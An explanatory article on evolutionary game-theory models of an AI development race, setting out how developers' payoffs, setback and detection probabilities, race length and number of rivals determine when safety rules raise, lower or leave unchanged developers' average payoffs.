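# Does regulation help or hurt in a simulated AI race?

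## The simulated race and how its developers learn

Race models of AI development are mathematical games in which developers compete to be first to build a powerful AI system, and each decides whether to take safety precautions. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that skips them pulls ahead. Since 2019 researchers have used these games to study whether outside rules, such as inspections, penalties or subsidies, lead to better outcomes than the race would produce without them. The answer depends on how often careless work ends in a setback, how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners, how long the race lasts and how the rules can be enforced. Rules help in some races, make no difference in others, and lower the developers' average payoff in the rest.

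Much of this work builds on a single model. Han, Pereira and two colleagues, based in Britain, Portugal and Belgium, set it out in a 2019 preprint, *To Regulate or Not*, and published the journal version in 2020.

### Why use a model, and is there a race at all?

Han and colleagues built a model because they had no ready data on an AI race. They also point to the Collingridge dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, nobody can foresee its effects well. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. A regulator must therefore either act early and guess at the effects or wait for evidence and risk acting too late. A model cannot supply the missing evidence, but it can show what a set of assumptions implies before the evidence arrives.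 *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) still describes direct empirical evidence on the question as limited.

People also disagree about whether AI development is a race. American officials often say it is. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", opens by claiming that the United States is racing to achieve global dominance in AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that this contest has no finish line and that leads don't last. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects instead that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish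 developer.

Some of this criticism leaves the model intact. *To Regulate or Not* invokes the Thomas theorem from sociology, which holds that if people believe a situation is real, their belief has real consequences. Developers who think they are racing will therefore cut corners whether or not there is a prize. Arbel and Tokson accept this point, and worry that talk of a race may create one. But the model's payoffs include an actual prize for finishing first, and every statement about which outcome gives developers a higher payoff depends on that prize. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, themselves count the focus on winner-takes-all contests as a gap in the existing models.

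### The rules of one race

In the basic version, two developers race over a number of rounds, and each chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it forward at speed s, which is greater than 1. The race length W is the number of rounds a developer needs if it always works safely. A developer that always works unsafely needs only W/s rounds, so with W = 100 and s = 1.5 it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, later made the end of the race random, so W became an average.

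Developers earn money from two sources. In each round they share an interim benefit b, the income from AI products they can already sell, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first also takes a prize B, and developers that tie split it. In their main examples, Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1 and B at 10,000. Whether a race counts as short or long depends on how the prize, spread over the rounds, compares with the interim benefit. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than 4, so the race is short. If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the race is long.

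Unsafe developers face two dangers. The setback probability p_r is the chance that a developer that is always unsafe loses everything it has earned, including the prize. This risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer is unsafe, so one that follows precautions in half its rounds runs half the risk. The detection probability p_fo is the chance, in each round, that unsafe work is discovered and earns nothing for that round. A detected developer keeps its speed and its claim on the prize, so detection is a much milder threat than a setback when the prize is large.

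These rules give the payoff from a single round, leaving out the prize and the setback:

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Two safe developers split the market, and each pays c for its precautions. A safe developer facing an unsafe one also pays c. It gets the smaller share, b/(s + 1), unless detection removes the rival's product from the market for that round, in which case it gets all of b. The unsafe developer gets the larger share, sb/(s + 1), if it escapes detection. The last entry, for two unsafe developers, combines two cases. If neither is detected, they split the market. If only the rival is detected, the other developer gets all of b. Adding the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives (1 − p_fo²) × b/2.

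With the values above, s = 1.5 and no detection, safe work earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe work earns 2.4 and 2. Unsafe work therefore earns more whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of two players tempted to betray each other. But in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual betrayal leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. Here, two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, because the unsafe pair saves the cost of precautions. Without detection, the setback is therefore the only reason to work safely in this model.

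### Three strategies over a whole race

Each developer follows one of three fixed strategies throughout the race. Always Safe takes precautions in every round, and Always Unsafe never does. Conditionally Safe takes precautions in the first round, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. It represents a developer that would like to be careful but is unwilling to be the only one.

Han and colleagues then calculate each strategy's average payoff per round against each of the others. In the table below, SS, SU, US and UU are the one-round payoffs from the previous table, with the developer's own choice first and its rival's second.

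| Strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + US) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (s/W) × (US + (W/s − 1) × UU)] |
| Conditionally Safe | B/(2W) + SS | (s/W) × (SU + (W/s − 1) × UU) | B/(2W) + SS |

The formulas are easier to follow with numbers in them. Take a short race with W = 100, s = 1.5, no detection and a setback probability of 0.6:

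| Strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| Always Unsafe | 61 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| Conditionally Safe | 51 | 2 | 51 |

Two Always Safe developers tie, so each gets half the prize, or 50 per round, plus 1 from the market. Always Unsafe always finishes ahead of Always Safe. It needs only two thirds of the rounds that Always Safe needs, so the full prize is worth 150 per round to it, and 2.4 from the market brings its total to 152.4. It has a 40% chance of avoiding a setback and keeping that total, so its average payoff is about 61 per round. Always Safe gets 0.6 from the market and no prize. Two Always Unsafe developers split the prize, and each averages 30.8 per round after accounting for the same risk of a setback.

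Conditionally Safe does surprisingly badly against Always Unsafe. In ordinary repeated games the threat to answer in kind is one of the best-known ways to protect cooperation, because the cheat loses future gains. In a race the first round already decides the matter. Always Unsafe comes out of it half a step ahead, both developers then move at the same speed, and the prize goes to the one in front. Retaliation raises the loser's income from 0.6 to 2 and costs the winner almost nothing. (The entry for Conditionally Safe has no factor for the setback, even though it works unsafely in every round but the first. That fits the 2021 paper, which counts only the winners' unsafe rounds toward the setback.)

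In these papers, welfare means the developers' average payoff. In the example, welfare is 51 when every developer is safe and 30.8 when every developer is unsafe, so safety is the better collective outcome. Welfare does not include harm to the public. Han and colleagues examine a version in which one developer's setback also hurts its rivals in the race, but not the public.

### How the developers learn

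The model so far doesn't determine which strategy developers will adopt, so Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how traits spread and social scientists use to study imitation. They imagine a population of 100 developers. Each races against the others in pairs, and its success is its average payoff over those races. From time to time, a developer compares itself with another and may copy the other's strategy, which is called social learning.

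The chance of copying follows the Fermi rule, a formula borrowed from statistical physics. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, a 2006 paper by Arne Traulsen, Martin Nowak and Jorge Pacheco, introduced it as a way to cover everything from random drift to strict imitation of the better earner. If developer A earns f_A and developer B earns f_B, then A adopts B's strategy with probability

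1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The intensity of selection, β, measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. When β is zero, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another, regardless of their payoffs. When β is large, developers almost always copy better earners and almost never copy worse ones.

Suppose 99 developers in the example are Always Safe and one is Always Unsafe. The unsafe one meets only safe rivals and earns 61. The safe ones average about 50.5, because each occasionally meets the unsafe one. When β is 0.1, the value in the main figures of Han and colleagues, a safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one has a 74% chance of becoming unsafe, and the unsafe developer has a 26% chance of becoming safe when it compares itself with a safe one. If β were 0.01, these chances would be 53% and 47%, so payoffs would have only a weak influence on behavior.

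If developers only copied each other, they would all eventually use the same strategy and nothing more would change. The model therefore adds rare random changes of strategy, which represent experiment or error. Han and colleagues assume these are so rare that the population always settles on a single strategy before the next one occurs. At most two strategies are then present at any time, so the researchers only need to calculate the chance that a lone newcomer's strategy takes over the other 99 developers, which is called the fixation probability. If payoffs made no difference, it would be 1 in 100.

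In the example, the strategy of a lone Always Unsafe developer takes over an Always Safe population with a probability of about 65%. The strategy is most likely to die out at the start, when a single switch back to safety would eliminate it. Once a handful of developers have adopted it, it is nearly certain to take over. With β at 0.01, the probability falls to about 11%, still well above the 1% expected from chance alone. A lone safe developer in an unsafe population earns 0.6 while the others earn about 31, and its strategy has practically zero chance of taking over.

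The population moves between three states (all Always Safe, all Always Unsafe, all Conditionally Safe), and the fixation probabilities between every pair of strategies determine how often it makes each move. This process is called a Markov chain. The papers plot its stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state over a very long run. A figure of 90% for Always Unsafe therefore means that the whole population is unsafe 90% of the time, not that 90 developers in 100 are cutting corners at a typical moment.

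There is a shortcut for comparing two strategies. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if its lone newcomer is more likely to take over a population of the other than the reverse. In a large population this holds for strategy A when

(A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + (B against B).

A passes this test if it earns more than B against a rival that is equally likely to play either. In the example, Always Safe scores 51 + 0.6 = 51.6 and Always Unsafe scores 61 + 30.8 = 91.8, so the population becomes unsafe even though all its members would earn more if all were safe. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of these methods, explains that the test holds under the Fermi rule at any intensity of selection, so the direction of the result does not depend on the value assumed for β. Han and colleagues compare this test with the welfare comparison to sort races into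 those where rules would help and those where they would not.

This model of learning assumes that races happen repeatedly and that developers can see what others earned in them, but a race for a dominant position in some field of AI may happen only once. It also assumes that developers judge strategies by their average payoff. A strategy that yields 152 four times in ten and nothing otherwise is about as attractive to them as a guaranteed 61, although a real company that lost everything would not survive to make up the loss in later races.

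The assumption that developers very rarely experiment may matter too. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a similar model to the choices of human players, the best match had weaker selection and more random change than their reference setting. In such a population several strategies coexist, and the takeovers described above are less clear-cut. The two researchers also added a fourth strategy, often left out of earlier race models, which opens with an unsafe round and then copies its rival.

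### Two other ways to study the race

Economists more often use equilibrium analysis, which assumes that players understand the game and choose what is best for themselves, given what the others will do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, study a company that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a field such as medicine. The builder invests in performance and safety, the adapter adds to both, and they share the revenue. If a rule requires only the adapter to meet a minimum level of safety, the builder can anticipate this and invest less in safety itself. A weak minimum can therefore leave the final product less safe than no rule would. Imitators like those in the race model could not plan this response in advance and would have to try it by chance and see that it was profitable.

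Modelling developers as imitators helps predict the outcome when a game has more than one equilibrium. If the setback probability in the worked example rises from 0.6 to 0.7, Always Unsafe earns 45.7 against a safe rival, less than the 51 that Always Safe would earn, so nobody in a safe population gains by cutting corners. Nobody in an unsafe population gains by becoming careful either, because Always Safe earns only 0.6 against an unsafe rival, while Always Unsafe earns 23.1. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and a regulator could not tell from that alone which to expect. The risk-dominance test favours Always Unsafe, by 68.8 to 51.6, and under imitation the population ends up unsafe nearly all the time.

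More recently, researchers have had language models play the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) describe the rules and the current state of the race in a prompt and ask the model to choose a move. The choices come from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and strategies do not spread by imitation. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the evolutionary predictions as a rough benchmark and warn that their runs are not samples from an evolutionary population. They also test whether a model can follow the game before they interpret its moves, because some models that recalled the rules well were poor at tracking the race or working out expected payoffs.

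### What "regulation" means in these models

The original model contains no regulator. Its only enforcement is the detection probability, which Han and colleagues call a simple form of regulation, and nobody in the model pays for the monitoring. When they conclude that a race needs regulation, they mean that social learning leads developers to behave in a way that earns them less than the alternative would. Later papers add different instruments to the game to test whether an actual rule could correct this, and at what cost.

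A fine reduces an unsafe developer's payoff but not its speed, so in a short race it must be large relative to the prize to deter unsafe development. A slowdown reduces speed directly. In the 2021 paper by Han and colleagues, a safe developer can give up some of its own speed to slow a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it. It can also reward a rival that was safe, again giving up some of its own speed to help the rival go faster. Competitors enforce both measures, which is quite different from what most people mean by regulation.

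A minimum standard, the instrument in the model of Laufer and colleagues, penalizes any company whose investment in safety falls below a set level. This requires a model in which safety comes in degrees, whereas a developer in the Han model either takes precautions in a given round or does not. Developers can also bind themselves by agreement. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, an overview of this line of research, lists such commitments alongside incentives among the mechanisms that the group has tried in the race. Unlike the other instruments, an agreement binds only the developers that choose to join, and the 2021 paper cites climate and fisheries treaties as evidence that the promises of sovereign parties are hard to monitor and enforce.

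## When safety rules help, do nothing or hurt in a short race

Han and colleagues used the welfare comparison and the risk-dominance test to derive two thresholds for the setback probability in short races. These thresholds divide short races into three zones. Enforcing safety lowers the developers' average payoff in the low-risk zone, raises it in the middle zone and makes no difference in the high-risk zone.

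### The two thresholds

The prize per round in a short race is so much larger than market income and safety costs that the smaller terms hardly matter. Write v for B/(2W), half the prize spread over the rounds of a safe race. This is what each of two safe developers gets. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they reach it in fewer rounds, so it is worth sv per round to each of them if they avoid a setback. Safety therefore gives the higher average payoff when

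v > (1 − p_r) × sv, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The second threshold comes from the risk-dominance test. Always Safe gets v against a safe rival and no prize against an unsafe one. Always Unsafe takes the whole prize from a safe rival, worth 2sv per round, and splits it with an unsafe one for sv, and it keeps these sums with probability 1 − p_r. Safety spreads unaided when

v > (1 − p_r) × 3sv, which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

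Conditionally Safe has the same threshold, because it too loses the prize to Always Unsafe. The size of the prize cancels out of both formulas, and the speed advantage is all that remains:

| Speed advantage s | Safety pays developers more above | Safety spreads unaided above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

In this model, a larger speed advantage from cutting corners narrows the range in which a safety rule helps and widens the range below the first threshold, in which a rule hurts. The range in which a rule helps lies between the two thresholds and is 2/(3s) wide.

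### What a rule does in each zone

B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, as before, but the detection probability is now 0.5. Two safe developers still earn 51 each per round, whatever the setback probability. Two unsafe developers earn 75 + 1.5 each if they avoid a setback, and a lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns 150 + 1.2. The table gives their average earnings after accounting for the risk of a setback. Its last column assumes that the rule works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce.

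| Setback probability | All safe | All unsafe | One unsafe among safe | Imitation leads to | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | unsafe | −10.2 |
| 0.4 | 51 | 45.9 | 90.7 | unsafe | +5.1 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | unsafe | +20.4 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 23.0 | 45.4 | unsafe | +28.0 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | safe | 0 |

A setback probability of 0.2 puts the race in the innovation zone. Developers cut corners on safety there, and on average they gain more by finishing faster than they lose to ruinous setbacks. A rule that made them all safe would lower each developer's payoff by about 10 per round, or one sixth, which these papers define as over-regulation. The short race's highest average payoffs are in this zone, where risk is low and the speed advantage is large.

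At a setback probability of 0.6, the race is in the dilemma zone. As in the earlier example, a developer that abandons safety earns 60.5, and the safe developers copy it until all of them earn 30.6. Enforcing safety gives each developer another 20 per round. This gain rises with the setback probability to about 33 just below the upper threshold, then drops to zero above it because developers choose safety anyway.

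The dilemma zone has two parts. Up to a setback probability of about two thirds, a lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns more than they do, so unsafe development spreads again as soon as enforcement stops. Between two thirds and the upper threshold, everyone being safe and everyone being unsafe are both equilibria, as in the earlier example with a setback probability of 0.7. The difficulty there is getting an unsafe population to become safe, so a temporary rule might have a lasting effect. Under imitation with random changes of strategy, the population would eventually return to unsafe development, but with strong selection that could take a very long time.

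Safety prevails unaided in the compliance zone, but not necessarily quickly. At a setback probability of 0.9, a lone safe developer in an unsafe population earns 1.8 per round while the others earn about 7.7. Safe developers start to earn more than unsafe ones only when they number about 15 in the population of 100, because they need each other to win a share of the prize. With β at 0.1, the payoffs imply that a lone safe developer's strategy takes over about once in a thousand attempts, but safety dominates in the long run because the reverse takeover almost never happens. A population that started out unsafe could therefore stay unsafe for a long time, and a rule could shorten the wait. Han and colleagues similarly allow that encouragement may be useful even in the two outer zones when developers are still experimenting and don't reliably copy the best earners.

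### A regulator that does not know the zone

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) concludes that only the dilemma zone needs governance. To act on that advice, a regulator must know both the setback probability and the speed advantage, and early in a technology's life it usually knows neither. Some of the same researchers gave broader advice in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They called short races "AI sprints" and wrote that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate. The thresholds don't support regulating every sprint, because a short race with a low setback probability is in the innovation zone.

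Suppose a regulator considers every setback probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and enforces safety in every short race. With the payoffs above, the average developer gains about 3 per round, because the gains in the dilemma zone slightly outweigh the losses in the innovation zone. If the speed advantage is 2 instead of 1.5, the average developer loses about 7. So not knowing the risk doesn't rule out a general rule, even when only the developers' payoffs count. Whether the rule helps developers on average depends on how much time the precautions take, which a regulator may be able to measure before it can measure the danger.

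### How much is finishing early worth?

The innovation zone exists because Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round, which makes a prize that arrives after 67 rounds worth one and a half times as much as the same prize after 100. This measure is reasonable for a company that moves straight on to another race of the same kind, but much less reasonable for a race that happens once.

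Suppose developers care about their total income from one race. Two safe developers earn 5,000 each from the prize and 100 from the market. Two unsafe developers that avoid a setback finish in 67 rounds and earn about the same. Speed doesn't raise the pair's combined income, so any risk of a setback makes safety the better collective choice. The innovation zone disappears, and the dilemma zone covers setback risks from 0 to about 0.66.

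Most people would choose something between these extremes, because money now is worth more than money later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month. If a round in the example lasts a month, an unsafe pair collects the prize 33 months sooner, so the prize is worth about 9% more to them at that rate. The lower threshold then falls from 0.33 to about 0.08.

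Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They race through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main example, three labs finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months. The example assumes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and Gan presents its numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The case for a rule depends on how much the labs as a group gain from haste. In this example they gain little, because their combined prize is almost the same whenever they arrive, though each lab wants to arrive before the others.

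### Why more developers widen the dilemma zone

With N developers in a race, the lower threshold stays the same. Safe developers split the prize N ways, and unsafe developers do too but in less time, so N cancels out when their payoffs are compared. The upper threshold rises because each developer has a stronger incentive to act unsafely while the others stay safe.

A setback probability of 0.8 illustrates this. With two developers, each gets 50 per round from the prize if both are safe. A lone unsafe developer takes a prize worth 150 per round but keeps it only one time in five, for an average of 30, which is less than it would get by being safe. With five developers, the equal share falls to 20 while a lone unsafe developer still averages 30, so cutting corners becomes the better choice.

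The general formula follows from the risk-dominance test for groups, which adds up a strategy's payoffs over every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers. A safe developer wins a share of the prize in only one of these mixes, the one in which all N are safe. Its share is then B/(NW) per round. An unsafe developer always wins something: the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, and so on down to one Nth. Its payoffs add up to

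(1 − p_r) × (sB/W) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N).

Call the sum in the last bracket H_N. Safety spreads unaided when 1/N is greater than (1 − p_r) × s × H_N, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

With N = 2, H_N is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 − 1/(3s) again. For a speed advantage of 1.5, the results are:

| Developers in the race | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
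| 10 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

In a race of ten developers, safety would spread on its own only if a developer that skipped every precaution faced near-certain ruin. Han and colleagues attribute this to larger groups being more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

Gan also finds that labs race harder as their number grows, for a partly different reason. A catastrophe in his model destroys every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the loss. With three labs, each ignores two thirds of the danger its speed adds. This result assumes that the number of labs does not change the total danger at a given pace. If each additional lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

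### Does it matter if rivals share the risk?

In the model so far, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the risks of an AI race, unlike those of climate change, fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone. In the appendix to the original paper, they also test a version in which a disaster at an unsafe developer takes a fraction γ of its safe rival's payoff, from none of it (γ = 0) to all of it (γ = 1). They report that both thresholds in a short race stay the same and that sharing the risk makes little difference to how often developers are unsafe.

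The algebra is correct, but the test is weak. A safe developer that races an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so a disaster can only reduce its market income. In the example, that income is 1.8 per round after the cost of precautions, and it falls to 0.72 with γ at 1 and a setback probability of 0.6. The difference is very small next to payoffs of 30 or 50. The payoff when everyone is safe cannot change, because no disasters occur, and Han and colleagues also leave the payoff when everyone is unsafe unchanged.

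Suppose two unsafe developers can each cause a disaster that ruins both. At a setback probability of 0.2, the chance that neither causes one is 64%, so each earns about 49 per round instead of 61.2. That is less than the 51 they would earn by being safe, so the example of over-regulation becomes a case for a rule. The dilemma zone then runs from about 0.18 to 0.71. With five developers, they earn more by being safe once the setback probability reaches about 0.08. The lower threshold stays the same only if unsafe developers are immune to each other's disasters, or if a single disaster strikes them all at once.

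The upper threshold also depends on the assumption that the prize disappears when an unsafe winner suffers a setback. In many real contests, the runner-up would inherit the market. If the surviving developer takes the prize, and setbacks are private and independent, caution becomes far more attractive because a careful developer collects whenever a careless one fails. The dilemma zone almost vanishes, because safety gives the higher average payoff above a setback probability of about 0.58 and spreads unaided above 0.59. Below about 0.58, unsafe development is better for the group as well, since two fast attempts are more likely to produce one success. The case for a rule in the original model therefore depends heavily on failures destroying the prize for everybody, which fits poorly with the assumption that the risk is private.

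Other models of shared catastrophe distinguish whether sharing the risk changes what developers do from whether it changes how valuable a rule is. The appendix does not distinguish these questions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI system, and a failure ruins both of them. Each player compares going first with going second. The harm from a catastrophe appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does not make either player wait. This agrees with Han and colleagues about behaviour. But a worse catastrophe widens the gap between what the players do and what would be best for them jointly, so restraining them becomes more valuable.

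The cancellation occurs only if a player's own restraint does nothing to avert the catastrophe. If a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system, a player who holds back only gives up the prize. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and a large enough shared danger can support a stable agreement to be careful. In Gan's intermediate position, a lab that slows down removes the danger it would have added, so the shared risk restrains it, but only in proportion to its own stake. Which view is most accurate depends on how many rivals there are and whether they would keep racing alone.

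### Harm to people outside the race

All of these comparisons count only what happens to the racers. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues write that rules for short races must balance the speed of innovation against the risk of negative externalities, meaning harm to others, but the payoffs that determine the thresholds do not include such harm. Gan also leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes, and says that his common rule therefore differs from what would be best for society.

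Adding the missing term is simple. The calculation that follows is not taken from any of these papers. Let D be the harm to outsiders, per developer and per round, when unsafe development ends in a setback. Ignoring market income and safety costs as before, a safe developer contributes v to the total, and an unsafe one contributes (1 − p_r) × sv − p_r × D. Safety is better when

p_r > (s − 1)v / (sv + D).

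With D at zero, this is the original threshold of 1 − 1/s. If D is 15v and s is 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.03. In the example, 15v is 750 per round, or 50,000 over a race of 67 rounds. So this is the case in which one developer's setback costs outsiders five times the prize. Smaller harms also matter:

| Harm to outsiders from one setback | Safety is better above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
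| A tenth of the prize | 0.28 |
| Equal to the prize | 0.11 |
| Five times the prize | 0.03 |
| Ten times the prize | 0.02 |

At a setback probability of 0.2, enforced safety lowered each developer's payoff by about 10 per round, but enforcement helps overall once the harm exceeds about a third of the prize.

The upper threshold does not move, because developers copy whoever earns the most and this harm does not reduce their earnings. When the harm equals five prizes, the dilemma zone runs from 0.03 to 0.78 and covers nearly all of the former innovation zone. A law that made developers pay for the damage would change their behaviour as well, provided they could afford to pay.

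This result has two limits. In the model, a setback means that a developer loses everything it has earned, which could be a ruined product or a bankruptcy that outsiders barely notice. D is also an average over all setbacks, so a harm of five prizes could mean that every setback does that much damage, or that one in a hundred does a hundred times as much and the rest do none.

Outsiders also benefit from new technology, and may benefit sooner if developers hurry. Suppose outsiders gain ten times as much as developers when the technology arrives, and a setback destroys those gains along with the prize. Harm worth five prizes then lowers the threshold only to 0.17. Over-regulation is still possible when society is included, but it depends on the ratio of public harm to public benefit, and the race model doesn't include either quantity.

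## What detecting unsafe work changes

Enforcement has been perfect so far, meaning that a rule made every developer safe. Detection, the only enforcement in the original model, is much weaker because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only one round's market income. This penalty is too small to matter in a short race but can decide the outcome of a long one. For long races, Han and colleagues surprisingly recommend less monitoring.

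### Short races: a small penalty beside a large prize

In the worked example with a setback probability of 0.6, an unsafe developer among safe ones earns about 61 per round if inspectors never catch it and 60 if they catch it every round. The safe developers earn 51, so they copy it in both cases. Over the 67 rounds it needs to finish, an unsafe developer caught every round loses about 160 in market income, while the prize is 10,000. Safety spreads unaided when the setback probability is above about 0.78, and detection in every round lowers that threshold only to about 0.76.

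Making the penalty last longer doesn't change the results for short races, because the penalty still doesn't affect the prize. Han and colleagues tested this in an appendix, where a detected developer also loses its market income for several later rounds. When they studied sanctions in 2021, they left detection out of the payoffs because the other quantities were enough to explain short races. Pham and colleagues also gave their language models the round payoffs without detection.

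Inspections could still deter unsafe work in short races if the penalty were stronger. If a single detection disqualified a developer from the prize, which none of these versions allows, even a 1% chance of detection per round would cut an unsafe developer's average payoff from 61 to about 32, well below the 51 of a safe population. The developer would get through its 67 rounds undetected only about half the time. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of AI creators and their users, creators likewise have robust incentives to be safe only if monitoring is affordable and the penalties are meaningful.

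### Long races: market income decides

If the contest lasts a million rounds, the market pays out 400 times as much as the prize, so the contest is closer to ordinary competition for customers than to a race. With these payoffs, Han and colleagues place the boundary between the two at around 10,000 rounds.

Without the prize, two safe developers earn b/2 − c each per round, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × (1 − p_fo²) × b/2. Safety therefore gives the higher average payoff when

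p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

The speed advantage doesn't affect this comparison, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly whatever their speed. With b = 4 and c = 1, precautions use up half of a safe developer's income. Without detection, the setback probability must therefore reach 0.5 before unsafe work costs as much. This threshold falls to 0.33 when the detection rate p_fo is 0.5, and to zero when p_fo is about 0.71. Above that rate, developers earn more by working safely even if unsafe work never causes a setback. Two safe developers earn 1 each at every detection rate, so the threshold falls only because detection reduces what unsafe developers earn.

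Imitation has thresholds of its own. Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe above exactly half the payoff threshold. For Always Safe, the test compares SS + SU with (1 − p_r) × (US + UU), using the one-round payoffs from the original model. With s = 1.5, this gives:

| Detection probability | Safety pays developers more above | Conditionally Safe resists unsafe work above | Always Safe resists unsafe work above |
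|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |

Detection helps Always Safe far more than Conditionally Safe. When inspectors catch the rival of an Always Safe player, that player gets the whole market for that round. A Conditionally Safe player has usually switched to unsafe work by the time inspectors catch its rival, so they may catch that player too.

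### Why developers stay safe when unsafe work would pay more

The table shows that without detection, developers tend to stay safe when the probability of a setback is between 0.25 and 0.5, although they would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Unsafe work gives the higher average payoff up to 0.5, but Conditionally Safe can compete with it from 0.25. This dilemma is the reverse of the one in short races.

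Retaliation explains the difference. It came too late to affect the prize in a short race, but a long race has several hundred thousand rounds. A developer that responds to unsafe work by working unsafely itself after the first round therefore does so for almost the whole race.

At a setback probability of 0.4, developers earn 1 each if all are safe and 1.2 each if all are unsafe. When Conditionally Safe meets Always Unsafe in the model, Conditionally Safe earns 2 and Always Unsafe earns 1.2. A lone Conditionally Safe developer in an unsafe population therefore earns much more than the other developers. With β at 0.1, its strategy takes over the population about 6% of the time, while a lone unsafe developer takes over a Conditionally Safe population only about 0.3% of the time. The population ends up unsafe about one seventh of the time.

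However, the payoff of 2 is hard to defend because it depends on the convention that only the winner's unsafe rounds count toward a setback. This convention hardly matters in a short race, where the loser has little to lose, but it produces the result in a long one. If Conditionally Safe ran the same risk as its rival for doing the same work, it would also earn 1.2, and its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the same as the payoff threshold. At a setback probability of 0.4, the population would then be unsafe about three quarters of the time. So without detection, the reversed dilemma comes more from this convention than from mutual copying.

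The reversal is better supported where detection is fairly likely and setbacks are rare. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) examines a long race with a detection probability of 0.6 and a setback probability of 0.1, in which developers are either always safe or always unsafe. Two unsafe developers earn 1.15 each, and two safe ones earn 1 each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 0.86 and the safe one earns 2.04. Each developer therefore earns more by working safely, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual roles swapped, because unsafe work is the cooperative choice.

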